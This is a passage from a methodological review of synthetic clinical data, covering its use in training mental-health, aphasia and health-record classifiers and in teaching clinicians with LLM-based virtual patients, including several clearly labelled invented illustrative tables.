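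In *High-Accuracy Prediction of Mental Health Scores from English BERT Embeddings*, Moell and Sand Aronsson (2025) had Gemini 2.5 write first-person accounts paired with PHQ-9 totals, and checked by hand that the accounts fitted their scores. They turned each account into a list of 768 numbers and fitted a regression model to predict the total. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.92), with a typical error of about 2 points on a 27-point scale. Similar models reached an R² of 0.95 for a social anxiety questionnaire and 0.85 for one on post-traumatic stress.

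No real patient contributed to the training or the test, and Moell and Sand Aronsson state that the results do not imply generalization to real patients' text. The manual check makes the task even easier because it favors accounts that match their scores, and real patients' accounts often don't. The R-squared also depends on the spread of the scores. An R-squared of 0.92 with that error implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. If a group of patients had scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model with the same error would have an R-squared of only 0.72.

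In the notation used earlier, where *s* is the severity level and *x* the text, a model trained on a generator's output learns to work backwards from *q*(*x* | *s*):

q(s | x) = q(x | s) × q(s) / q(x)

A synthetic test measures how well the model has learned *q*(*s* | *x*). Real patients follow *p*(*s* | *x*), and the two differ if the generated text is unlike what real patients write or if the synthetic data has different proportions of mild and severe cases.

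Reweighting the records corrects the proportions before training. A developer who has already trained the model can adjust its predictions instead. In the earlier example, severe cases make up 5% of real patients and 25% of the synthetic set, so the odds of "severe" are 1 to 19 in reality and 1 to 3 in the training data. The developer therefore multiplies the model's predicted odds by 3/19, about 0.16. A transcript the model rates as 50% likely to be severe then has a probability of about 14%. Only a test on real patients can measure how much error comes from the generator's wording.

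A study from Mexico suggests that synthetic clinical notes can reveal their labels more clearly than real ones do. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* (Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González, 2026) describes 374 short notes from first interviews at a screening service. The notes record brief answers about matters such as the patient's fears and personality. Specialists had labeled each patient as having no suicidal behavior, suicidal thoughts, a plan or an attempt, after an interview and a validated questionnaire. When five specialists tried to recover the label from 20 of these real notes alone, they were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four categories. Clinicians who read 20 synthetic notes by GPT-4o, however, reportedly found that most fitted their intended category. The team calculated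 no agreement figures for the synthetic notes, so this result only hints at label leakage.

### Replacing real data

Replacing real training data with synthetic data usually lowers accuracy, and the broadest evidence for this comes from images. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*, reviewed 160 studies and found that models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. For outlining structures such as tumors, the median loss was 10.2% on the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline. They judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

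Pilgram and colleagues tested replacement on tabular health data, with columns such as age, diagnosis and length of stay. They built seven kinds of generator from 12 large collections and trained two kinds of model on the synthetic data to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The table gives the median area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

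| Real collection | Decision trees, trained on real | Decision trees, trained on synthetic | Neural network, trained on real | Neural network, trained on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births in Ontario | 0.923 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Canadian health survey | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| California hospital discharges | 0.810 | 0.666 | 0.854 | 0.824 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 0.957 | 0.771 | 0.931 | 0.740 |

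Pilgram's team describes the losses as low overall. That fits the neural network, which lost 0.034 or less in ten of the 12 collections, but the decision trees lost more than 0.1 in seven. A developer who tested only the neural network on the California data would approve a dataset that makes the decision trees perform much worse, so the test has to use the kind of model the developer will deploy.

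The study focused on hallucinated patients, which it defines as synthetic records that match nobody in the full real collection. Their median share of the synthetic records was 99.1%. Some are impossible, such as a woman with prostate cancer, but most are probably unusual combinations of ordinary values. The team did not count the impossible ones separately. The share of hallucinated patients hardly affected the predictions. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.0002 for each additional percentage point, or by 0.02 from 0% to 100%.

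Pilgram and colleagues suggest that the mismatches mostly involve details unrelated to the outcome, or rare codes that seldom appear in the test. That is plausible, and it means a dataset can be useful without containing real people. It is less reassuring about rare patients, because AUC averages over everyone with the outcome, so a generator could scramble the records of a small severe group without changing the AUC much. The analysis also covers only one fifth of the generators, those whose hallucination rates varied enough to study.

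In *HASS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on synthetic speech detected the logopenic variant of primary progressive aphasia better than classifiers trained on real recordings. This degenerative brain disease begins with trouble finding words. The team used Gemini 3 to add false starts, detours around missing words and sound errors to fluent sentences at three severity levels. A speech synthesizer read the results in 95 voices, and also read control sentences that had only ordinary hesitations. The team trained the classifier on these 12.8 hours of audio and tested it on real recordings from four collections. Its AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.850 for the classifiers trained on real recordings, and it identified 90% of the patients, compared with 66%.

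The baseline in this comparison was weak. Each real-trained classifier learned from patients in one collection and healthy speakers in another, so it could partly learn to tell microphones and rooms apart, which would not help it on recordings from elsewhere. In the synthetic set, patients and controls have the same voices and synthesizer. The result may mean that well-matched synthetic data can beat a small real dataset with a built-in flaw. The AUC gap of 0.042 is also smaller than the standard deviation across test rounds, which was 0.076 for the synthetic-trained classifier and 0.122 for the others. Some of the test may have been too easy, because one group of patients named objects, counted and read aloud while the healthy speakers in the same test did ordinary storytelling and description tasks.

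Li and colleagues did not take the obvious next step of training a classifier on real and synthetic speech together. They also report no results by severity, although their generator produces speech at mild, moderate and severe levels.

Rule-based synthetic data has been harder to evaluate on real patients. In *Generating Completions for Fragmented Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models*, van Vaals, Matusevych and Tsiwah (2024) trained four language models to complete the broken sentences typical of Broca's aphasia. They made the training data by dropping 70% of words such as "the" and "in" and half of the verbs, adjectives and adverbs from everyday sentences, which produced fragments such as "Band have very night." The models learned to restore the originals. On synthetic sentences, their completions were close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity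 of 0.87 to 0.88.

For the authentic speech from AphasiaBank, nobody knew what the speakers had meant to say, so the team could only judge the completions by reading them. One model sensibly turned "Because kid in here" into "Because there is a kid in here." Another turned "And he is" into "And he is not." The models often left the shortest utterances unchanged. The training data excluded synthetic sentences of fewer than three words, so it had no examples of the one- and two-word utterances typical of severe Broca's aphasia.

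van Vaals and colleagues had a warning before they trained anything. A simple classifier could tell their synthetic sentences from authentic aphasic ones with 83% accuracy. It told authentic aphasic sentences from healthy ones with 80% accuracy. By that measure, the synthetic sentences were at least as far from aphasic speech as healthy speech is. The test takes minutes and needs no labels beyond "real" and "synthetic", so a developer can run it before paying for any training.

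### Adding synthetic data to real data

Supplementing real data works better, though the gains are mostly small. In the imaging review, adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with median improvements of 4.3% in accuracy and 5.3% in recall (also called sensitivity), the share of true cases that a model finds. Outlining improved by 1.2%.

Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, tested how the benefit of synthetic notes depends on the amount of real data. They had 630 real notes on operations in children with cleft lip or palate, and used GPT-4o to write synthetic notes for three of the procedures. A classifier then identified the procedure each note described, and every test note was real. Adding synthetic notes to the full set of real training notes made no difference. When the team kept only 5% of the real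 notes on the target procedure (three or four notes for cleft lip repair), synthetic notes raised AUC from 0.915 to 0.929 for cleft lip and from 0.935 to 0.949 for cleft palate. With 10% of the notes, the result improved slightly for cleft palate and got slightly worse for the other two procedures.

Even the gains at 5% are doubtful. The cleft lip result had a standard deviation of 0.056 across random splits of the data, four times the gain. Each test set had 8 to 28 real notes on the target procedure. Cox and colleagues tried four ratios of synthetic to real notes and highlighted whichever did best on the test notes, which favors the synthetic arm. Their prompts also included real notes as examples, and the paper does not describe keeping those notes out of the test sets. The model in the scarce condition may therefore have benefited from more real notes than its official three or four.

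Emergency medicine has a similar result. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) used ambulance reports to generate 4,414 conversations between medics, patients and bystanders, labeled with 43 diagnoses. The team trained models to name the diagnosis as early as possible in a conversation and tested them on 60 human conversations. Training on the synthetic conversations together with 89 human ones gave the best overall performance. The paper calls the human conversations real-world, but its comparison of datasets lists both sources as role-play, one with seven diagnoses and the other with three. The test therefore involved no actual emergencies and covered at most ten of the 43 diagnoses. Acted conversations are a reasonable stand-in when nobody can record real ones, unless the generator also wrote the actors' scripts, as in the German study of medical history forms.

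*Evaluating the utility of large language models* supplemented real aphasic speech with synthetic text. The main task was to spot agrammatic utterances, in which the speaker leaves out small words and endings. On 74 real test passages, logistic regression trained on real speech had an F1 score of 0.689, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.386 without fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the two language models on real and synthetic text but reported their scores only on synthetic passages, where logistic regression still did better (0.758 against 0.653 and 0.508). The paper therefore leaves open whether fine-tuning on synthetic text helps a language model recognize real agrammatism, which matters more than the comparisons it reports.

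A second task in the same study did have a full comparison on 600 real passages. Adding synthetic text raised Llama's F1 score from 0.856 to 0.887 and changed Gemini's from 0.752 to 0.745. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The label was whether the wording was unusually hard for an older language model, GPT-2, to predict, so even a clear gain would not have directly shown better clinical performance.

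Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Improved Depression Prediction*, used a language model to summarize real interviews and write new ones from each summary with a different depression score. This filled in severity levels that had too few examples, and they report better prediction of depression severity, though their abstract gives no figures. The method is attractive because each synthetic interview starts from a real one, but it risks label leakage. The summary stays the same while the score changes, so the language model has to express the new score in its own way.

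### When synthetic data helps

The table shows results on real test data for studies that had at least two of the three arms. The row for Villagomez-Garcia's study shows the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the suicidal and non-suicidal groups.

| Study | Task and measure | Real only | Synthetic only | Real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanadian and colleagues | Suicidal posts, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
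| Villagomez-Garcia and colleagues | Suicidal behavior in notes, macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Pilgram and colleagues | California discharges, decision trees, AUC | 0.810 | 0.666 | |
| Li and colleagues | Progressive aphasia, AUC | 0.850 | 0.892 | |
| Cox and colleagues | Cleft lip, all real notes, AUC | 0.981 | | 0.977 |
| Cox and colleagues | Cleft lip, 5% of target notes, AUC | 0.915 | | 0.929 |
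| *Evaluating the utility of large language models* | Unusual wording, Llama, F1 | 0.856 | | 0.887 |

Only two of the studies ran all three arms. In both, synthetic data alone did worst and the mixture did best, although the mixture's advantage in the first was one point. In the second study's range, the higher figure comes from a preliminary comparison and the lower from the final protocol. The final protocol kept all 11 notes from non-suicidal patients for testing, so the model's only training examples of such patients were synthetic.

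Synthetic data seems to help most when there is very little real data of the kind the model needs. It adds nothing once the model trained only on real data is near its limit, as with the full set of operative notes. Including some real data in the mixture also helps, because it limits how much the generator's quirks can distort the model. In He's experiments on repeated training, most of the benefit likewise came from the first quarter of real reports. Synthetic data worked well as a replacement for real data when the real dataset was small and flawed, or when the generator had learned directly from thousands of real records and the outcome was easy to predict, as with births in Ontario.

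Synthetic training data plausibly works less well for subjective labels than for factual ones. An operative note for a cleft lip repair mentions the lip, so a generator with surgical knowledge is very unlikely to get the label wrong. Judging suicide risk depends on how real people talk when they are at risk, which a generator can only approximate. The two studies of suicidal behavior fit this expectation, as their models trained only on synthetic data lost 15 points of accuracy and 0.08 of macro F1. But performance also fell on some factual labels, with decision trees predicting outcomes from hospital discharge records losing as much as 0.15 of AUC. The studies also differ in their generators, models and kinds of data, any of which could be the cause. None of them isolated the effect of label type by having one generator write text for several labels, from plainly factual to a matter of opinion,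 and comparing the loss for each on real patients.

### Results for each severity level

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss every severe case. About 0.6% of US adults have severe depression by PHQ-8 total. In a test on 10,000 adults, 60 would have severe depression at that rate. A model that labels everyone "not severe" is right about the other 9,940, so its accuracy is 99.4%.

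A model that finds 48 of the 60 and wrongly flags 5% of the others (497 people) is right about 48 + 9,443 = 9,491 people, so its accuracy is 94.9%. A developer choosing by accuracy would reject it for the model that finds no severe patients, which scores 4.5 percentage points higher. Recall is 80% for the useful model and 0% for the other. However, only 48 of the 545 people the useful model flags (9%) are severely depressed.

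On the Spanish screening notes, which are real data, two models were slightly less accurate than giving every patient the most common label. The final model for separating suicidal from non-suicidal patients had an accuracy of 0.86. Each test round contained all 11 non-suicidal patients and about 73 suicidal ones, so labeling everyone suicidal would have scored about 0.87. The model recognized roughly one of the 11 non-suicidal patients. A second model, which sorted the suicidal patients into three levels, had an accuracy of 0.73, while labeling everyone as having made an attempt would have scored 0.77. The second model found 90% of those who had attempted suicide, 24% of those with a plan and 3% of those with suicidal thoughts.

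Studies therefore need to report results for each severity level and each training arm. The invented figures below are for a classifier that assigns a severity level to each of 300 real speakers with aphasia.

| Level | Real speakers in the test | Correct, trained on real only | Correct, trained on real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 140 | 112 (80%) | 126 (90%) |
| Moderate | 90 | 54 (60%) | 63 (70%) |
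| Severe | 45 | 18 (40%) | 16 (36%) |
| Very severe | 25 | 10 (40%) | 5 (20%) |
| All | 300 | 194 (65%) | 210 (70%) |

Adding synthetic data raised overall accuracy by five points but halved the share of very severe speakers whom the model classified correctly, so a reviewer who saw only overall accuracy would approve the data. One would expect this result from a generator that writes convincing mild speech but gives its "very severe" speakers too many words.

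It also matters which wrong level the model assigns. If it placed all 20 misclassified very severe speakers in "severe", it would be slightly off, but if it placed them in "mild", some people who can hardly speak might miss out on therapy. The report should therefore include the confusion matrix, a full table of true levels against predicted levels. In *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, the most accurate of four prompts for judging aphasia severity was right 33% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The confusion matrix shows that it labeled 57% of severe cases as mild.

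### How many real severe patients a test needs

The precision of a recall figure depends on how many real patients there are at that level, however large the rest of the test is. If the true recall is *p* and the developer wants an estimate within *d* of it 95% of the time, the number of patients needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01 = 61.5, so 62 severe patients.

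| Expected recall | Margin | Real severe patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 246 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 97 |

Finding 62 adults with severe depression in the general population would require testing about 10,300 people. Recruiting from clinics is quicker and does not bias recall as long as the severe patients there resemble those the model will be used on. Clinic recruitment does distort the share of flagged people who are truly severe, so the developer has to recalculate that share using the actual prevalence of severe depression where the model will be used.

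Real data from people with severe aphasia are scarce. The collection mentioned earlier that combined 25 speech datasets had only 78 speakers with severe impairment, spread across several disorders. Reserving 62 of them for testing would leave 16 for training. The strongest practical argument for synthetic training data is that it frees the few real severe cases for testing, but this works only if developers don't use those cases to build the generator.

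Several recordings of one person do not count as several patients. If each patient contributes *m* samples and the model's results on samples from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of patients is

n = (number of samples) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Ten patients with six samples each give 60 samples, close to the target of 62. But if samples from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 samples carry about as much information as single samples from 17 patients. Cox's team avoided a related problem by keeping all of a child's notes in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was not tested on children it had been trained on.

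Comparing two training sets takes more patients than measuring one model. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 0.7 to 0.8, a developer would need roughly 290 severe patients for each model if the models were tested on different people. Testing both models on the same patients reduces the number, sometimes greatly, because the comparison then depends only on the patients on whom the models disagree. Random resplitting, as in Cox's ten repeats, makes the average steadier but adds no patients, so the standard deviation between splits is not a margin of error for new patients.

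The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for recall near 0 or 1, where an exact or Wilson interval is better. The Spanish model recognized one of 11 non-suicidal patients, and the Wilson interval for that recall is 2% to 38%.

A small test can still rule a model out. If a model misses all eight severe patients in a test, its true recall is very unlikely to exceed 31%, because a model with a higher recall would find at least one of the eight more than 95% of the time. If it finds all eight, its recall could, by the same calculation, be as low as 69%, and it would then miss almost one severe patient in three.

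## Using synthetic patients and transcripts to teach clinicians

Students, like classifiers, learn what an illness looks like from the examples they get. Teachers can give them virtual patients or generated transcripts. A virtual patient is a computer simulation that students interview by typing or speaking, and a language model now usually writes its answers. A generated transcript is a finished text that students read and score. Both are cheaper than simulated patients, the trained people who act as patients in many medical and nursing schools.

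### Learning from a few cases

A classifier trained on 10,000 transcripts can tolerate 500 misleading ones if their errors are random, because the other 9,500 outweigh them. A student may see only six transcripts. If 5% of transcripts are misleading, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one of the six is, in which case misleading transcripts make up at least a sixth of what the student has seen.

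Unlike a classifier, a student has an instructor who can point out the generator's errors. Pittman and colleagues printed a Mistral transcript in which the cat in the tree has become a dog that barks and occasionally meows. People with aphasia do say "dog" for "cat", so a student could mistake this for a symptom, but an instructor can explain that it is the generator's error. Instructors are less likely to correct omissions, such as the absence of patients with very severe aphasia.

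Clinicians in training also learn from how a patient reacts to them. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to practise with a virtual patient, with or without written AI feedback on their replies. Everyone chatted with one virtual patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for twenty, and then chatted with a third for ten. Software labeled the skills in each reply.

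The share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points between the first and last chats among those who practised without feedback. It rose by 5.4 points among those with feedback, though chance could explain that rise. The 15-point difference is a fairly large effect (0.72 standard deviations). Badly judged suggestions became less common in both groups, by 5.9 and 5.5 points.

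Louie and colleagues attribute both changes to the patients' behavior. The prompts told the patients to doubt advice and encouragement, so learners found that advice had little effect and gave less of it. But the patients reacted much the same to warm replies as to cold ones, so learners without feedback gradually stopped offering warmth. Even so, between 88 and 92 of the 94 participants rated each patient as authentic.

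The last patient had different problems from the first, which may account for part of the fall in empathy, but not for the difference between the groups. The software also measured the four skills imperfectly, with F1 scores from 0.56 to 0.77. Because the final chat was with another virtual patient, the study does not show how these counselors would treat a real patient.

### Ten language models compared with actors

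Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, measured how closely virtual patients resemble actors playing patients. They used 21 transcripts, containing 1,095 question-answer pairs, of clinicians interviewing actors about respiratory complaints. Annotators turned each transcript into a patient profile listing symptoms, medical history and habits. Each of ten language models then played the patient, answering each of the clinician's questions using the profile, a running summary and the ten most recent messages.

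| Feature | Actors | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 12.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) |
| Interjections per answer | 1.12 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.96) |
| Variety of vocabulary | Lower than every model | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Repetition of words | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Similarity of content to the actor's answer | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Similarity of answer to question, clinical embedding | 0.841 | Mixtral 8x7B (0.874) |
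| Similarity of answer to question, general embedding | 0.597 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.665) |
| Mix of emotions | 69.3% neutral | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

No model matched the actors best on every feature. Mixtral 8x7B matched them best on one measure of how closely answers follow questions, but its answers averaged 89.7 words, almost seven times the length of the actors'. The top result is uncertain because the paper's main text lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the ten models, but its appendix lists Gemini 3 Flash.

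All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the actors. The team evidently scored each answer separately, since the reported test statistics are too large to come from 21 whole transcripts. Except for Mixtral 8x7B's, the answers averaged about 12 to 41 words, too short for a reliable score on MTLD, one of the team's measures. The finding probably holds anyway, because GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the actors' (11.8 words) and still used a more varied vocabulary.

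The table's per-answer counts understate the shortage of interjections, such as "um" and "oh". Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 0.89 per answer and the actors 1.12, but the model's answers averaged 36 words, so it produced about 2.5 interjections per 100 words, compared with 8.7 for the actors. A student who practises only with such patients will get little experience of listening to patients who hesitate.

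Every model also followed the clinician's question more closely than the actors did. When asked about chest pain, an actor might say, "It's more the cough, really," while a model would say, "No, I haven't had any chest pain." Students who train with these models may get too little practice at steering a patient back to the question.

This study compared the models with actors, and an actor playing a breathless smoker is not afraid of having lung cancer. The models gave neutral answers 18.3 percentage points less often than the actors and showed more fear, disgust and sadness. These differences count as errors in the study, but the models' answers could be closer to how real patients talk. Recordings of real consultations would be needed to check this.

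The clinician's questions were also fixed in advance. The clinician asked the next question even if the model had already answered it, so the comparison covers the models' phrasing but not how an interview with them would develop. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check their measures against the judgment of clinicians or learners, and they recommend using the measures to screen models before human evaluation.

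### Trials with learners

*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested SOPHIE, an animated woman with incurable lung cancer who talks with learners by video. The study randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to 30 minutes of practice with SOPHIE, including automated feedback, or 30 minutes of reading about the same skills. Participants talked with a human actor before and after. The actor scored each conversation, as did four other actors who watched the recordings without knowing the participant's group or which conversation came first.

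On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and the reading group from 0.59 to 0.65. Haut and colleagues estimated SOPHIE's additional gain at 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). However, the groups finished only 0.02 apart, and most of the additional gain comes from the SOPHIE group's lower start. People who score low partly by bad luck tend to do better the second time, so adjusting the final scores for the first ones would probably give a benefit between 0.02 and 0.09.

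*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) followed 50 British medical students for a year. For the last three months, 22 of them could practise with SimPatient, a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, in addition to their usual teaching. The outcome was the communication station of the students' regular objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners score students on timed clinical tasks.

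The SimPatient group improved by 11.0 points relative to the pass mark and the others by 6.1. The estimated benefit was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.6 to 22.4. The standard deviation of students' scores was about 22 points, so the interval runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave students too few emotional cues to respond to. That is plausible, but a trial this small could easily have missed a useful effect.

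The largest comparison, *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025), had medical students at two universities train once with a talking virtual patient and once with an actor, in random order. At least one survey was completed by 378 students. No examiners assessed the students, who rated their own skills 1.14 points higher on a 10-point scale after the virtual patient and 1.50 points higher after the actor. The virtual patient cost £33.48 per student and the actor £61.75. Part of the saving came from having no instructor in the virtual session, so no teacher could correct a misleading patient.

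| Study | Learners | Compared | Learners' own ratings | Skill as scored by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | 94 novice counselors | Virtual patient with or without AI feedback | No clear difference in confidence | Change in empathy 15 points better with feedback, scored by software |
| Haut and colleagues | 51 students and clinicians | Virtual patient with feedback, or reading | Perceived improvement 4.31 against 3.83 out of 5 | Additional gain of 0.09 out of 1, scored by actors |
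| Wang and colleagues | 50 medical students | Usual teaching with or without a virtual patient | Satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 (virtual-patient group only) | Additional gain of 4.4 exam points, possibly chance |
| Tyrrell and colleagues | 378 medical students | Virtual patient or actor | Satisfaction 8.09 against 9.21 out of 10 | Not measured |

Learners' self-ratings are a poor measure of their skill. In Louie's trial, the counselors who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and questioning, but their empathy declined.

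Extra practice may explain much of the benefit that some studies report from virtual patients. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, students who used a virtual patient later scored higher than those who worked with actors, but they had also completed more practice rounds in the same time. The difference shrank once the researchers adjusted for practice and starting scores. The chance to practice more, and at any time of day, is still a good reason to use virtual patients, but the higher scores are not evidence that virtual patients portray illness better than actors do.

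None of these trials measured how learners treated real patients. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, found no study that had followed learners from AI practice into real consultations. A 2020 study from Singapore, summarized in *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education*, came closer by interviewing six clinical teachers of nursing students who had trained with virtual patients and completed clinical placements. The study had no control group, so the teachers' opinions cannot show what the training added.

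Scores from the practice software are no substitute either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* that, before their study, no one had tested whether such scores match those of independent examiners.

### What realism ratings can show

Developers often ask clinicians whether a synthetic patient seems real. How useful the answers are depends on how many clinicians gave ratings, whether they knew which cases were synthetic, whether they saw single cases or whole sets, and whether they could tell how severe each case was meant to be.

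Li and colleagues had three experts score 50 real and 50 synthetic heart-disease consultations out of 10. The real ones averaged between 9.67 and 10 on four criteria, and the synthetic ones between 7.51 and 8.49. A language model gave the same real dialogues 8.78 to 9.18 and the synthetic ones 8.40 to 9.06, so relying on the model alone would have hidden most of the gap.

The experts' scores also depended on what the dialogues were compared with. Human raters gave dialogues from the same generator 9.17 to 9.56 when they scored them alongside output from weaker versions of it. A developer who reported only those scores could claim near-perfect quality. Having the same raters score real cases in the same session largely solves this problem. It also cancels out any general leniency, which matters when there are only two or three raters.

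Li and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which dialogues were real. If the experts knew, the near-perfect scores for the real dialogues are less informative, since people are unlikely to mark down a conversation they know took place.

*Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* describes a study in which 20 medical students interviewed AI patients and human volunteers through the same text interface, without knowing which was answering. The students rated the AI patients slightly higher for keeping to the case script (4.32 against 4.08 on average). The comparison is fair, but software can keep to a script more easily than people can, and real patients forget dates and contradict themselves. The students had also met few real patients to compare with.

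Even experienced, blinded raters miss mode collapse when they see cases one at a time, so they also need to see sets of perhaps 15 side by side.

Realism scores also do not show whether a transcript conveys the intended severity. Li's experts rated roles, question order, coherence and text quality, but not how ill the patient seemed. A clinician who already knows that a transcript is meant to be "severe" will tend to look for signs of severity. Asking clinicians to judge severity without seeing the label is a much harder test.

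High ratings can also miss the fault that matters most for teaching. Louie's team used only virtual patients that independent counselors had rated at least 6 out of 7 for readiness as a training partner, yet learners' empathy declined with these patients. A better check would have been to send each patient a warm reply and a cold reply at the same point in the conversation and compare the responses.

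### Transcripts for speech-language pathologists

Pittman and colleagues propose using their synthetic aphasia transcripts to train speech-language pathologists as well as software. The only expert check they mention is that two speech-language pathologists interpreted the transcripts. The paper does not describe how many transcripts each pathologist read, whether the pathologists knew the severity levels, or what they concluded.

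The printed samples do not suggest that a clinician could tell the severity levels apart. The paper gives four rule-based examples without their severity labels. Fillers and missing words become more common from the first to the fourth, but all four mention the cat, the tree, the ladder and the fire department. The rules also insert fillers such as "yup" and "nope" at random points. Speakers tend to hesitate before a word they cannot find, and a student would not learn that clue from these transcripts.

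The answer key is a more immediate problem. The team offers each transcript's count of correct information units for training clinicians, but the program that produces the counts ignores context. In the sample where the fire department rescues "the dog", a student who correctly refuses to credit "dog" would probably disagree with the key and lose a mark.

Teaching also needs far less data than model training. AphasiaBank is small for training a language model but large enough for a class, and educators can already use it. Transcripts that trained raters have scored by hand would make a much better answer key than synthetic ones, if instructors could use them. Synthetic transcripts would be most useful for teaching very severe aphasia, but the generators are least convincing there.

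### A blinded sorting test

A sorting test would show whether clinicians can recognize severity in these transcripts. It would use 60 synthetic Cat Rescue transcripts from each generator, 15 at each of the four levels, and the same number of real ones from speakers whose Aphasia Quotient is known. An assistant removes stage directions and labels, puts all the transcripts in the same format and shuffles them. If fewer than 15 real speakers have very severe aphasia, the researchers should include them all and report the number.

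At least five speech-language pathologists who had no part in building the generators then each independently sort every transcript into mild, moderate, severe or very severe, without knowing how many belong to each level. Afterwards, they mark which transcripts they think a program wrote. With one generator, each clinician rates 120 short texts, which takes about two to three hours.

A clinician who guesses will place about 15 of the 60 synthetic transcripts correctly, and will place 22 or more correctly less than 5% of the time. Beating chance is a low standard. Accuracy on the real transcripts is a better one, because even experts cannot always infer a person's severity level from one picture description. The invented results below show how many transcripts a typical rater places at the intended level.

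| Intended level | Real speakers | Generator with a lost gradient | Generator with exaggerated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Severe | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Very severe | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| All | 37 of 60 (62%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |

The first generator fails because the raters call almost everything mild. The second has the highest score but also fails, because its levels are easier to tell apart than those of real people. Students who trained on it would expect every patient to fit neatly into a category. A good generator would score close to 62%, and raters would make the same kinds of mistakes as on real transcripts, mostly confusing neighboring levels.

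The raters should then read the transcripts in sets of 15 from the same severity level, with some sets all real and others all synthetic, and judge how much the speakers in each set differ. This would expose a generator that keeps producing the same severe patient, even if each transcript is convincing on its own.

A generator that passed both parts would still need a trial with students. An instructor could have half a class practise scoring synthetic transcripts while the other half practised on real ones, then test everyone on recordings of people with aphasia whom neither group had encountered.

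## Deciding whether a synthetic dataset may be used, and documenting it

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 synthetic aphasia transcripts in which the severe speakers sound like mild ones. Its programmers can safely use them to check that a new program opens the files and saves the scores. But students or classifiers trained on the same transcripts would learn an inaccurate picture of severe aphasia. A reviewer's approval therefore has to specify a particular use.

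### Evidence for each use

| Use | Evidence needed | Failure that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Every field is present and in the right format, and the set includes odd inputs such as empty transcripts | Text copied from a real patient, or plans to quote accuracy from the test |
| Classroom practice with an instructor | Clinicians who cannot see the labels recognize severity about as well as they do in real transcripts, and a person has checked the answer key | Severity levels that clinicians cannot tell apart, or an unchecked answer key |
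| Supplementing real training data | Results on real patients at each level, compared with a model trained on the same real data alone | A clear loss of recall at any severity level |
| Replacing real training data | The dataset passes the checks on severity, population, vocabulary and variety, and the model works on enough real patients at each level | No real patients to test on, a missing level, or a flat or reversed severity gradient |
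| Validating a clinical product | Results on real patients, with synthetic cases only as an addition | Synthetic text as the main evidence |

An instructor can use part of a dataset even if the dataset as a whole does not pass. A course may need only twenty transcripts, so the instructor can read them all, discard the poor ones and correct the answer key by hand. Reviewing 10,000 training records this way is impractical.

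Supplementing real data with synthetic data is easier to justify than replacing it. In the imaging studies that Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez reviewed, supplementing was associated with median gains of 7.8% in precision (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) and 4.0% in AUC. The decision must still rest on the results for each severity level, not on an overall gain.

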